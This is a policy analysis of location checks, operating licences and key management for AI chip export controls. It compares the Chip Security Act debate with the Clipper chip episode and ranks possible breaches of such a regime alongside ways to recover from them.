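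A party that holds the only copy of monitoring data can withhold it from the others, as Iran did with the IAEA. From February 2021, Iran let some IAEA cameras continue recording but kept the recordings, promising to hand them over if the United States lifted sanctions. The IAEA never received them, and Iran removed the cameras in June 2022. A chip treaty would be safer if every party immediately received its own copy of each measurement.

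Nuclear inspectors also have a physical advantage, because uranium has the same properties whoever enriched it and the IAEA can measure a sample with its own instruments. An inspector can count AI chips, but remote attestation depends on a key inside the chip that the chip's maker certified. Unless other countries helped design the chip and watched its production, they would be relying on an instrument that one side had made.

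### States that cannot make the chips

Few states can design or make advanced AI chips. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each type of nuclear equipment on the main international control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips require, and no alternative matches its scale. Belfield would use this concentration to support an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA. States that did not meet its standards could not import advanced chips.

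The concentration makes a treaty easier to enforce but makes it harder to share control equally. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state with its own chip industry could leave a shared ruleset by making new chips without it. Its existing chips would still need the quorum's approval, so the change would be gradual and the other members would have time to react. A state with no chip industry could not do this. If Brazil were one of five keyholders, its signature would count only on chips whose makers had included its public key, and the producing countries could omit that key from the next generation of chips.

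*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls the reluctance of leading AI nations the most immediate objection to verification hardware. It replies that chip makers would prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones, and that countries with export controls would gain a more precise tool than an embargo. These are good reasons to agree on common hardware, but the United States could try to get the same benefits by imposing its own standard, without giving anyone else a veto.

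The most credible partners are therefore countries whose cooperation the United States needs. No country has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has TSMC. If Washington ignored either government's refusal to sign, that government could withhold supplies, although both depend on American military support and might hesitate. A quorum of these partners could restrain a US agency that misused its power. China would probably regard them as a single bloc, and would want its own veto before relying on the system.

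## The case against any mandated holder

Opponents of the Chip Security Act think the law should not create these powers at all, whoever holds them. Their strongest argument is that no holder stays safe for as long as the chips last. Thieves can break into an honest holder's systems, a court can order the holder to cooperate, and a later government can replace the people who run it. Not creating a key that can stop a chip would prevent both its theft and its forced use.

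Nvidia published the best-known version of this argument in August 2025, soon after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). In the blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that the company's GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways in) and should not have them. He argued that good security relies on several layers, so that one failure cannot bring down a system, while a kill switch creates a single point of failure. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold.

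The post is about controls that can disable a chip and does not discuss timed location checks. Reber accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's tracking feature. Other opponents have extended the argument to location checks, and they make three claims that need separate answers.

### Security, accuracy and sales

Critics argue that a mandated access point makes every chip that has one less secure. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a non-profit, points out that American and allied governments buy the same chips as everyone else. An intruder who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where military or other sensitive systems are. If the mechanism could also alter a chip, the intruder might disable the chip, which could endanger lives in a hospital without a backup. Chips already sold would keep their flaws even after Congress or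 BIS updated the rules. The June 2026 amendment would require tracking only for chips abroad, but chips in the United States would still be at risk if Nvidia shipped the same firmware everywhere.

O'Grady's second claim is that location data will mislead. Owners can easily fake some kinds of evidence, and timed checks are often too imprecise to identify a particular site. Even an accurate result needs interpreting, since a chip in Singapore could belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model. This is a good reason not to treat a passed check as proof of innocence. An inspector faces the same problem, because counting the chips in a Singapore data centre doesn't reveal who is renting them. A timed check can still reveal that a chip has left Singapore, so these problems make the checks less useful but don't show that they do harm.

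The third claim is that a mandate would hurt sales of American chips. In a 2026 statement, DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents 80 technology companies, expects Chinese companies to advertise their products as "tracking-free" if the Chip Security Act passes. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, similarly warned in March 2026 that rushed mandates could undermine global trust in American chips (DQIndia, *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*). TechNet, another industry group, fears that foreign governments would see even a limited check as American surveillance of their infrastructure and favour local suppliers in response.

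None of the three gives an estimate of how many sales companies would lose under the mandate. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that foreign customers provided about three quarters of American chip companies' sales in 2023. That figure is the share of sales at stake across every kind of chip, not the share companies would lose because of a tracking rule. Flynn also describes foreign worries about American technology as unfounded. If he is right, better information might calm them, although unfounded worries can drive customers away as easily as valid ones.

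CAIS Action Fund replies that the realistic alternative to tracking is to block exports to places where smuggling is common, and that chipmakers would then lose those customers at once. It adds that China cannot yet make enough chips to meet world demand. Even if the mandate would reduce sales less than a broader export ban, it may still reduce them more than leaving the rules as they are.

### The Clipper chip

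Reber and O'Grady both support the security claim with an episode from the 1990s. In 1992, AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, and that the government agreed to buy a significant number of AT&T's devices if they used it. The White House announced the NSA's design, the Clipper chip, in April 1993.

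The Clipper chip gave callers strong encryption but let the government listen when it had legal authority. It used key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a key for use under agreed conditions. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and the government kept it in two parts. To rebuild the key, an investigator would compare the parts bit by bit and write a 1 wherever they differed, so one part alone revealed nothing about the key.

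In February 1994, the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named the two holders of the parts. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does. The other was a division of the Treasury. Both answered to the president, so the split protected callers from a thief or a corrupt employee better than from an administration that wanted to misuse the system.

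At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit message called the Law Enforcement Access Field:

- 32 bits gave the chip's serial number.
- 80 bits contained the temporary key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key.
- 16 bits were a checksum, a short value that the receiving chip used to test whether the field was genuine.

The chip encrypted all of this with another key, which every Clipper chip shared. An investigator who intercepted the call would use the shared key to read the serial number, then send a written request to both holders for their parts of the chip's key. With the chip's key, the investigator could recover the temporary key and then the conversation. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything without a valid field, which was supposed to stop callers from leaving it out.

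In 1994, Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the Clipper chip's provision for government access. The chip checked the field meant for investigators with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until the chip accepted one. The user could then use Clipper's strong encryption while sending a field that was useless to investigators.

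O'Grady wrongly describes this flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* quotes Blaze's own draft, which states that none of the methods reveals the contents of encrypted traffic. The flaw helped users evade government surveillance without exposing their communications to outsiders. NIST also noted that the search took 28 minutes, too long to wait before a phone call.

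The episode is still a warning for chip regimes. The NSA had classified the design, but one outsider, Blaze, found a flaw in it using only the standard functions of a sample card. A chip owner trying to escape an operating licence would have far more money at stake than Blaze did.

### Why the government gave it up

NIST approved Clipper as a voluntary standard in February 1994, although it admitted that the vast majority of public comments were negative. Only AT&T ever made a full product with it. According to the digital rights group EFF (1994), a letter from Vice President Al Gore that July left Clipper a small role in telephones at most. The government promoted other forms of key escrow for several more years, using its control over encryption exports as leverage, and then relaxed the export rules.

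Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw, because the growing store of keys would have attracted thieves and Clipper needed special hardware when ordinary software could encrypt messages for almost nothing. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, conclude that the deciding factor was industry's argument that escrow would hold back American technology companies abroad. Their conclusion is plausible but not settled, because they interviewed only about a dozen people, some of whom may have wanted to defend their own part in events.

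None of these accounts involves a theft of the escrowed keys, so Clipper is better evidence for the claim about sales than for the claim about security. Even on sales, the comparison is imperfect, because anyone in the 1990s could download PGP, a free encryption program that spread around the world despite the export rules. A customer who dislikes tracking will have few good alternatives to an Nvidia GPU until Chinese chips are comparable and plentiful.

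### The argument of *Keys Under Doormats*

The best technical case against access for authorities came later, in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). It was written by 15 computer scientists and security experts, many of whom had worked on a 1997 study of key escrow. The director of the FBI and the British prime minister had both called that year for ways to read encrypted communications, and the paper replied that such access would create three general problems.

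Their first objection was that police access would reverse good security practice. Many messaging services delete each temporary key after use, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Police access would require keeping a key that can unlock old messages, and a thief could steal it.

"Keys Under Doormats", a 2015 paper on law enforcement access to encrypted data, argued that such access would make systems more complicated. Every new feature can interact with others in ways nobody planned, and developers around the world would have to build and test this one. Secret features are especially hard to test. When the NSA examined telephone switches with government-mandated wiretapping functions, it found security problems in every one submitted.

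The last problem was that whoever held the keys would become a target. Engineers normally keep such valuable keys offline or divide them among several people. Abelson and colleagues thought this impractical for police access, because investigators want answers quickly. The 1997 study had reached a similar conclusion about keys that must be both highly secret and always available.

Abelson and colleagues also asked who would hold the keys when more than one government could want access. German companies might refuse to use a system that the United States could open, and China might demand access of its own. They wanted anyone proposing a law that requires such access to publish concrete technical requirements first, so that outsiders could look for weaknesses. Congress could require the same of proposals for AI chips without accepting the rest of their argument.

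### Does the comparison fit location checks?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have a good reply. CAIS Action Fund argues that a timed location check cannot read what a chip is computing, needs no new hardware and cannot slow or stop the chip. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) adds that the chip can confirm its location without sending any other data.

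A Clipper holder had secrets that could open private calls, whereas the operator of a landmark server needs only the chip's public key, which cannot decrypt or control anything. The operator has no master key to steal, and there are no old messages for a thief to unlock, so the objection about reversing good practice hardly applies.

The complexity objection applies here, though less strongly than for messaging. Some program must carry messages between the chip and the landmark, and a careless design could give intruders a route into the host computer. Nvidia already distributes such a program with Fleet Intelligence, and anyone can inspect its code. The bill does not force data centres to connect to the internet, which addresses TechNet's objection that many are deliberately cut off from it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July revision, already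 offered audits and company attestations as alternatives.

Mandated location checks could also put cloud customers' confidential data at risk. The checks would rely on a chip's device identity key, and customers use the same kind of attestation to confirm that a rented chip will protect their data. Smugglers would have a new reason to pay for laboratory attacks that extract these keys. If a smuggler's method spread, a dishonest cloud company could use it to deceive its customers. This weakness already exists, but the mandate could increase the number of people trying to exploit it.

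CAIS Action Fund overstates its case when it quotes Nvidia as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The quotation omits the preceding word in Reber's post, "optional", and a check required by law is not optional. Nvidia's position has also changed, since it now requires its foreign neocloud customers to use Fleet Intelligence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a government should impose the requirement, because both sides accept that software can report a chip's location without being able to disable the chip.

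The Clipper comparison fits some of the eight powers much better than others:

| Power | Does someone hold it already? | How well does the Clipper comparison fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing device identities | Yes, the chip maker | Poorly: the key vouches for chips but opens nothing |
| Signing firmware | Yes, the chip maker | Well, with or without a mandate: new firmware could expose data or stop the chip |
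| Receiving attestations | Yes, for customers who ask | Poorly, unless the rules add measures of workload |
| Running landmark servers | Partly, through Fleet Intelligence | Poorly |
| Keeping the registry | Partly, in sales records | In part: it is a concentrated target but cannot open or stop a chip |
| Issuing licences | No | Well: the holder can refuse to let a chip run |
| Setting the rules | Yes, BIS, for exports | Depends on what the rules require |
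| Revoking | Yes, for identities and firmware | Well for licences, less so for the rest |

Nvidia's control over firmware weakens its case against a mandated holder. Even if Congress passes nothing, Nvidia will still be able to sign firmware that changes what its chips do, and customers must trust its promise not to add a kill switch. Opponents of a mandate can fairly answer that it would add more targets for attackers and give another set of people power over the chips.

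ITI's complaint about workload checks is also stronger than its complaint about location. Flynn objected that the bill's latest version raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which might require companies to report on the tasks their customers run. Such reports would resemble Clipper more closely, because they would give a third party information about private activity. The June amendment no longer lists workload verification as a study topic, but its general wording could still cover it.

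### Operating licences are a harder case

Supporters cannot give the same reply about operating licences, which exist to let someone stop or slow a chip against its owner's wishes. That is close to the control Reber describes, even if the issuer never sends an "off" signal.

Licensing also recreates the problem of keys that must be both secret and always available. The usual remedies in the 2015 paper, keeping keys offline or splitting them, are hard to combine with renewing licences for a million chips every week. A location-check server, by contrast, can be down for a month without affecting anyone's work.

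In Petrie's designs, a thief with the licence signing key could keep smuggled chips running but could not use the key to switch off other people's chips, a point opponents sometimes get wrong. To stop those chips, the thief would have to block renewals until the licences ran out, or take control of the firmware as well. The more direct threat is that a lawful issuer could refuse to renew licences.

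Reber's examples include game consoles, casino machines and self-driving cars, which make the stakes look broader than they are, because the June amendment covers chips for data centres. But hospitals and air traffic systems may depend on services in those data centres, and the licensing authority might not know which ones. A long grace period and a permanent minimum level of use would reduce the harm from a mistake. They would not answer the basic objection, because an issuer that could never stop a useful amount of work could not stop a smuggler either.

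Opponents also fear that location checks will lead to licences. They have some evidence, since the May 2025 bill included a clause on studying ways to alter illegally acquired chips, and Representative Foster wants a licensing bill next year. O'Grady connected the study clause with the RAND and CNAS proposals for licences. Licensing is technically separate from location checks, but the two are closer politically because the registry and attestations built for location checks would make licensing easier. Congress could answer this objection by forbidding mandatory kill switches outright, which the June amendment does not do.

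### What opponents would rely on instead

The opponents accept that smuggling is a problem. They would mostly give existing methods more money, and each method has its own gaps:

| Method | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks by sellers | Compliance staff and slower sales | Shell companies with convincing papers, and sellers who want the sale |
| Inspections | Officers and travel for every visit | Chips that leave between visits, and convincing dummies |
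| Customs and intelligence work | Staff in several countries, and help from their governments | Chips that clear customs legally and move later |
| Rewards for informants | Payments, and staff to sort good tips from bad | Schemes whose members stay loyal or fear exposure |

Customer checks depend on the honesty of people inside the supply chain. In March 2026, US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, which builds servers with Nvidia chips, for allegedly diverting processors to Chinese buyers. If the allegation is true, a check on the customer would have relied on a company whose co-founder was helping to evade it. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment made the House committee's work on the chip security bill more urgent.

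Inspectors face similar deception. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly placed dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. An inspector who obtained a signed attestation from each chip would be much harder to fool, and would not need a landmark server or a permanent connection. Opponents who favour inspections have little reason to reject this check, since it uses functions the chip already has.

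More staff would help with inspections, customs work and intelligence. Flynn supports raising BIS's annual budget by $215 million, or about 90 per cent, to roughly $450 million. That increase is about 17 times the higher IAPS estimate for running a landmark network. The comparison favours the network, because BIS would spend the money on all controlled exports, and location checks would also need investigators to follow them up. Even so, opponents cannot claim that their alternative is cheaper.

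Paying informants could produce evidence that no ping would, because a warehouse worker or accountant can name the buyer, supply the invoices and explain where the chips went. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would set up rewards at BIS for people who report export violations (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*). American regulators already pay informants in securities cases a share of the fines, which limits the cost to taxpayers. But informants usually come forward after the chips have gone, and BIS could do little to protect an informant in China.

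It is hard to judge how much these methods miss today. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a CNAS estimate that 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in one year, though the number could be anywhere from tens of thousands to a million. Even tens of thousands would be too many for a few inspectors to trace.

The history of wiretapping partly supports opponents. Police warned in the 1990s that encryption would defeat wiretaps, but Blaze found that encryption never prevented police from obtaining evidence in the 3,194 wiretaps officially reported for 2010. Investigators had learned to get the same information elsewhere, often from a suspect's own computer. Export enforcers have fewer other ways to get information once a chip is inside China, where they cannot search a data centre or compel its owner to talk.

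TechNet wants experts to develop and test standards before Congress requires anything. That would reduce the risk of a badly designed mandate, provided somebody sets a deadline. CAIS Action Fund points out that the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as evidence that the technology is unproven. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds offers a way to resolve this, because outside examiners could test it on the GPUs already enrolled before Congress decides whether every exporter must do the same.

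## What a breach would allow, and how a regime could recover

Opponents of a mandate argue that no holder of these powers will stay secure for as long as the chips last. How much that matters depends on which power is compromised, because stealing a firmware signing key does very different damage from copying a list of data centres. An outage can cause harm without any theft, and a corrupt employee can do much of what a thief can while leaving logs that look normal.

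### Breaches of records and measurements

A copied chip registry would show where computing power is concentrated and who owns it. Satellite photographs and company announcements already reveal the largest data centres, so the copy would mainly add smaller and unannounced sites, their owners, and the number of chips at each. A foreign military could use it to choose targets, and a company could use it to estimate how large a model a competitor could train. IAPS thought that finding large clusters by timing alone would be impractical unless the estimates were accurate to within several kilometres, but a thief with a list of addresses would not need those estimates. Nobody could undo the theft, because moving a data centre is much harder than changing a password.

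An insider who altered the registry could hide a diverted chip by marking it as scrapped, or make an honest owner's chip appear to belong in another country. Only the honest owner would complain. Sending owners a signed receipt for every entry would give them evidence in a dispute.

Attestation records show which chips still run firmware with a known flaw, which would help anyone planning further break-ins. If the rules required workload measurements, the records would also show when a company was training a model.

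Tampering with a landmark server's clock or calibration could make the regulator misjudge where chips are, and overloading the servers could prevent checks. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst whenever a measurement fails to rule out a forbidden country. That makes sense for one slow chip, but during an overload it would put every honest owner in the region under suspicion. Some location methods still work when a certain share of the landmarks give false readings.

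Anyone who can edit the rules can change the results for thousands of chips at once. Raising the limit on a chip's response time by one millisecond lets it pass the check from another 100 km away. Owners would protest immediately if an insider tightened the limit, but they might never report it if the insider loosened it.

### Stolen identity keys

A thief with one chip's device identity key can impersonate that chip, which could hide that the real one has gone to China. The thief could also make an honest owner's chip appear to be in a forbidden country by answering its checks from there. BIS might then delay the owner's next order until an inspector had seen the real chip.

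Hiding 2,400 chips this way, the number the smuggler in Malaysia bought, would take 2,400 device keys. But someone with the private key for the root certificate, or for one of the intermediate certificates below it, could create any number of false chips. The damage would be worst if verifiers checked only the certificates and not a registry of the public keys recorded at sale. Cloud customers who rely on attestation to protect their data usually have no such registry.

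An insider with the power to revoke certificates could revoke those of legitimate chips, which would then fail every check, or could leave a stolen key valid. Personal computers have a similar weakness. Their Secure Boot feature keeps one list of trusted software signers and another of rejected ones. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, anyone with a certain kind of key can update both lists. A chip regime could instead have a different party control each list.

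### Stolen licence and firmware keys

A thief with a stolen licence key could keep barred chips running. The authority would probably not notice, because smuggled chips can accept licences offline. Destroying the key would be far more obvious, since every fail-closed chip would stop when its current licence ran out.

Theft of the firmware signing key would be even more dangerous. The thief could sign firmware that ignores licences, leaks data or stops the chip from working. Some of the damage might be permanent, because chips have counters and fuses that can only change in one direction. The thief would still need to get the firmware onto the chips. Smugglers would install it willingly, but reaching honest owners' chips would require another breach, such as one of the maker's update service.

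Chip designers can limit the harm by requiring a second signature on firmware. CHIPS Alliance (2024), an industry group, publishes the specification for Caliptra, an open-source security module for data centre chips. Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft have contributed to it. Caliptra can refuse firmware unless both the chip's maker and its owner have signed it. This protects an honest owner from a thief who has the maker's key, but it doesn't stop a smuggler, who would willingly add the owner's signature.

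Caliptra also contains startup code that nobody can change. This code takes a fingerprint of the firmware before running it and puts the fingerprint in a certificate, so a verifier would see that a chip was running an unfamiliar version. On a chip without this safeguard, false firmware could report whatever its author wanted.

### Ranking the breaches

The table lists breaches from most to least severe, judged by how many chips each could affect, whether it would hurt honest owners and whether anyone could reverse it.

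| Breach | Worst consequence | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key stolen | Chips in many countries stop, leak data or ignore their licences | A mass shutdown, at once; false firmware on smuggled chips, perhaps never |
| Licence key destroyed, or a long licensing outage | Every fail-closed chip stops | At once |
| Root or intermediate key stolen | Any number of false chips pass as real | Unlikely, unless verifiers compare public keys with the registry |
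| Licence key stolen | Barred chips keep running | Unlikely |
| Registry copied | Rivals learn where the chips are | Often only when someone uses or sells the data |
| Revocation lists or rules altered | Honest chips fail checks, or stolen keys stay valid | Quickly if honest chips fail, otherwise slowly |
| Landmark servers altered or overloaded | False or missing locations | An overload, at once; false timings, if other servers disagree |
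| One device key stolen | One chip's location is false | Perhaps, if the same identity answers from two places |

The most dangerous item for an attacker to obtain is the firmware signing key, which Nvidia already holds, although a government that expected a war might worry more about a copy of the registry. A regime that only checks locations would have no licence key that could be compromised.

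Theft of the root key, the licence key or the registry could go unnoticed for years. A holder should therefore spend more on detecting such thefts than their severity alone would justify.

### Licence length: outages against theft

Whether a system fails open or closed determines who is harmed when it breaks. If a location service fails open, chips keep running, so smugglers gain some time but honest owners lose nothing. IAPS also describes "region locking", which fails closed by disabling or slowing any chip whose location can't be verified. An overloaded landmark network would then shut down or slow honest data centres.

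For licences, the harm from an outage depends on how long each one lasts. Suppose an authority licenses 100,000 fail-closed chips for 30 days at a time. Each chip renews only when its licence expires, and the expiry dates fall evenly through the month, so about 3,300 chips renew every day. If the authority's system goes down for seven days, the number of chips that stop is:

100,000 × 7 ÷ 30 ≈ 23,300

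With 365-day licences, only about 1,900 of the 100,000 chips would have stopped by the end of the outage, compared with all of them under week-long licences like those in Petrie's example.

The longer the licence term, the longer a forged licence can keep working after the authority replaces a stolen key. Suppose a thief copies the licence-signing key on day 0 and the authority replaces it on day 90. A forged licence loaded onto a chip on day 90 lasts until day 120 if the term is 30 days, and until day 455 if it is 365 days. The authority could end either licence on day 90 by having updated chips reject everything signed with the old key, including licences already in use. But it would first have to send new licences to all 100,000 honest chips, or they would stop too.

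Most of those 120 days come from slow detection and replacement. Cutting the licence term to a week would bring the last day forward to day 97, while detecting the theft in 30 days instead of 60 would bring it to day 90.

Early renewal reduces the harm from outages without making licences longer. If chips renew three days before expiry, they all have between three and 30 days left when an outage begins. The share that stops is:

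(outage − days early) ÷ (licence length − days early)

A grace period, during which a chip keeps running after its licence expires, has a similar effect. The share of chips that stop is then (outage length − grace period) ÷ licence length.

| | 30-day licences | 365-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stopped by a 7-day outage, renewing at expiry | 23,300 | 1,900 |
| The same outage, renewing 3 days early | 14,800 | 1,100 |
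| The same outage, with a 3-day grace period | 13,300 | 1,100 |
| The same outage, with 7 days of either | 0 | 0 |
| Chips stopped by a 14-day outage, renewing 7 days early | 30,400 | 2,000 |
| Chips stopped by a 14-day outage, with a 7-day grace period | 23,300 | 1,900 |
| Last day of a forged licence after the theft | Day 120 | Day 455 |
| The same, with a 7-day grace period | Day 127 | Day 462 |

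Thirty-day licences renewed a week early look like the better choice. Chips would keep running through a week's outage, and forged licences would expire 335 days sooner than with annual licences. The authority would issue about 4,300 licences a day, compared with 3,300 if it renewed them only at expiry. Each new licence should replace the time left on the old one so that owners can't stockpile unused time.

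### What the simple figures leave out

A training run using 10,000 chips with evenly spaced expiry dates would lose about 14 of them an hour during an outage, and the data centre would soon run out of spares. Giving all the chips in a cluster the same expiry date would help, because a seven-day outage would then stop about 23 per cent of clusters and leave the rest unaffected.

A power cut could make an outage at the licensing authority much worse. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, notes that a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off. It could restart with another licence that its owner had saved. In the 2025 design, saved licences would not work after a restart, because each licence is tied to a random number that changes every time the chip restarts. A chip that lost power with weeks left on its licence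 could not restart until the authority was back.

Existing hardware also limits how short licences can be. The safest place to record used licences is in fuses, which a chip can blow but never restore. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of fuses may be free. At one fuse per licence, 100 fuses would last five years only if the licences averaged at least 18 days.

Staff shortages can cause outages, as server failures can. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg article on how staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS could slow chip exports. If officials had to approve renewals of operating licences, a backlog would stop chips that were already running. The US government shutdown of 2025 lasted 43 days, long enough for any 30-day licence to expire.

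### Chips that never accept the new key

The figures for stolen keys apply only to chips that receive the replacement key. If a chip stays offline and never accepts it, the thief can keep renewing the chip's licence for as long as the chip works. A barred owner has a strong reason to keep the chip offline, so replacing the key is least effective against the chips that the regime is mainly meant to stop.

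CNAS (2024) suggested that operating licences could help enforce legally required checks, because the authority could stop renewing the licences of users who refuse them. This would not work if a thief supplied those users with licences instead.

A designer could limit how much work any one key can authorise on a chip. After two years' worth of work, for example, the chip would require a licence signed with a newer key. The thief's gains from a stolen key would eventually end, but an honest owner who missed the update would also lose the use of the chip.

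### Recovery, step by step

**Detection.** The device that signs licences can count them. If officials approved 3,300 licences in a day and the device signed 3,307, the other seven need an explanation. This would catch an insider who misused the device, but not a thief who had copied the key and was using it elsewhere. Licence numbers can also reveal forgeries. If a chip's attestation shows that it has used licence number 57 and the authority has issued it only 40, at least one of the chip's licences is forged. Hidden chips send no attestations, so the authority should also examine any smuggled chips that customs officers seize.

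If someone steals a signing key, investigators must estimate when the theft happened, because they can no longer trust anything signed with the key since that date. A separate body could keep a dated copy of every genuine signature, so the authority would not have to cancel them all.

**Revocation.** IAPS compares chip checks to the registers that mobile networks use to block stolen phones. Blocking works because a phone is of little use without a network. An AI chip can compute without one, so revoking its identity makes it fail checks but does not stop it from running. Revoking a licence key affects only the chips that receive the revocation. If the authority revokes the key before honest owners have replacements, it will shut down their chips and leave smugglers' offline chips running.

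**New keys.** A chip needs a way to tell a genuine replacement key from one the thief made. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, deals with a similar problem when a chip changes owners. Its *Ownership Transfer* requires either the chip's creator or its current owner to endorse the new owner's keys. A licensing authority could likewise create a spare key in advance, store it far from the working one, and use it only to approve a replacement.

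A chip maker could replace a stolen root key without altering any chips, because the chips' own keys would still be secret. Petrie would have the maker keep a record of every device's public key, which it could use to issue new certificates under a new root. The work would fall on verifiers, who would all have to install the new root. According to a draft from the IRTF, a research body that works alongside the internet's main standards organisation, changing a device's list of trusted roots causes trouble, though disclosing it seldom does. A verifier that missed the change would reject the new certificates and keep accepting any that the thief issued.

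**Firmware updates.** If the licence public key is in the firmware, each chip needs an update to replace it. Microsoft has recently had to replace keys on a far larger scale, because the 2011 Secure Boot certificates on most Windows PCs began to expire in June 2026. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that most PCs would receive replacements automatically, but some would also need new firmware from the PC's maker, which might offer it only for models it still supported.

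The system fails open, so a PC without the new certificates still starts and runs normally. However, it cannot receive fixes for the startup process or new lists of revoked software, so it becomes less secure over time. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates* (2026) reports that Microsoft sent the certificates in phases, and only to PCs that had shown enough signs of updating successfully.

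Microsoft created the new certificates in 2023, which gave it about three years to roll them out. A licensing authority would have to move faster if a thief were already at work. A cautious rollout would give the thief more time, while a fast one could disable legitimate chips if the update had a fault. The authority would also need couriers or satellite links to reach data centres that are not connected to the internet. Petrie suggests both for delivering licences when the normal network is down.

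**Inspection.** Some chips' reports will remain unreliable because false firmware may have written them or a thief may have the device key. CSET proposes that inspectors follow up leads, but after a breach the leads may be false. Inspectors should therefore also choose serial numbers at random from an old copy of the registry and ask to see those chips. If 1 per cent of the chips had gone missing, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). With the chips spread over many sites, inspecting the sample could take one BIS officer most of a year.

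An inspector would look for damage to the chip's enclosure and could reinstall genuine firmware on the spot. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that such a regime should follow the approach of nuclear inspectors and aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

### Keys that nobody can change

How far a regime can recover depends on choices that designers made before the chip left the factory.

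| Key | Where the chip or verifier keeps it | Can anyone replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | Verifiers' software | Yes, without touching the chips |
| Licence public key, Petrie's 2024 design | Firmware | Yes, if the owner installs an update |
| Licence public key, Petrie's 2025 design | The chip's circuits | No |
| Maker's firmware public keys, Caliptra | A fingerprint of the full list, in fuses | The maker can revoke keys on the list but cannot add any |
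| Device identity key, Caliptra | Derived from a secret in fuses | No, but the owner can add another identity |

Caliptra can revoke up to four of a maker's main type of firmware key, so a maker that lists four has three spares. If thieves stole all four from the same vault, the spares would be useless. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* explains that once the factory has locked certain fuses, including those that hold the device's secret, nobody can overwrite them for the life of the chip.

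Caliptra offers a partial remedy for a stolen device secret. An owner can burn a new random number into spare fuses, and the chip combines it with the factory secret to create a new identity. A thief who copied the secret earlier cannot work out the new identity. But the thief could use the old identity to vouch for a fake replacement, so somebody must confirm by other means that the new one comes from the real chip. A regulator could do this during an inspection, but would then have to keep its own list of accepted identities, because CHIPS Alliance provides no general service for revoking them.

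The best protection for licence keys wired into a chip's circuits is to use a separate key for each batch of chips, as Petrie suggests. If 100,000 chips came in 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 5,000 of them. But if the authority kept all 20 keys in the same place, a single breach could expose them all.

Petrie would also mix several kinds of security circuit in each chip. Some would check licences with a secret shared with the authority instead of a public key, so stealing one signing key would not unlock the whole chip. The authority would then have to protect a large collection of secrets. For a million chips with 1,000 such circuits each, they would take up only 32 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick.

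### Who could suspend the checks

During an outage, someone must be able to tell owners that a failed check will not count against them. For location checks, an announcement from BIS would be enough. The House committee's March text, quoted by Rehman, and the June amendment both allow a reasonable time for repairs before a company must report a failed check. Commerce could write its rule so that an outage of the landmarks counts as repair time. The June amendment's general waiver would be too slow because it requires 30 days' notice to Congress.

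Suspending the licence requirement is harder, because a fail-closed chip needs a validly signed licence to keep running, and a public announcement doesn't change that. If the authority has lost its key, it cannot sign an extension either. Only preparations made in advance would help, such as a grace period built into the chip or a separate emergency key. The emergency key could also be stolen, so each chip should accept only one short extension from it, perhaps 14 days, to limit how much time a thief could gain.

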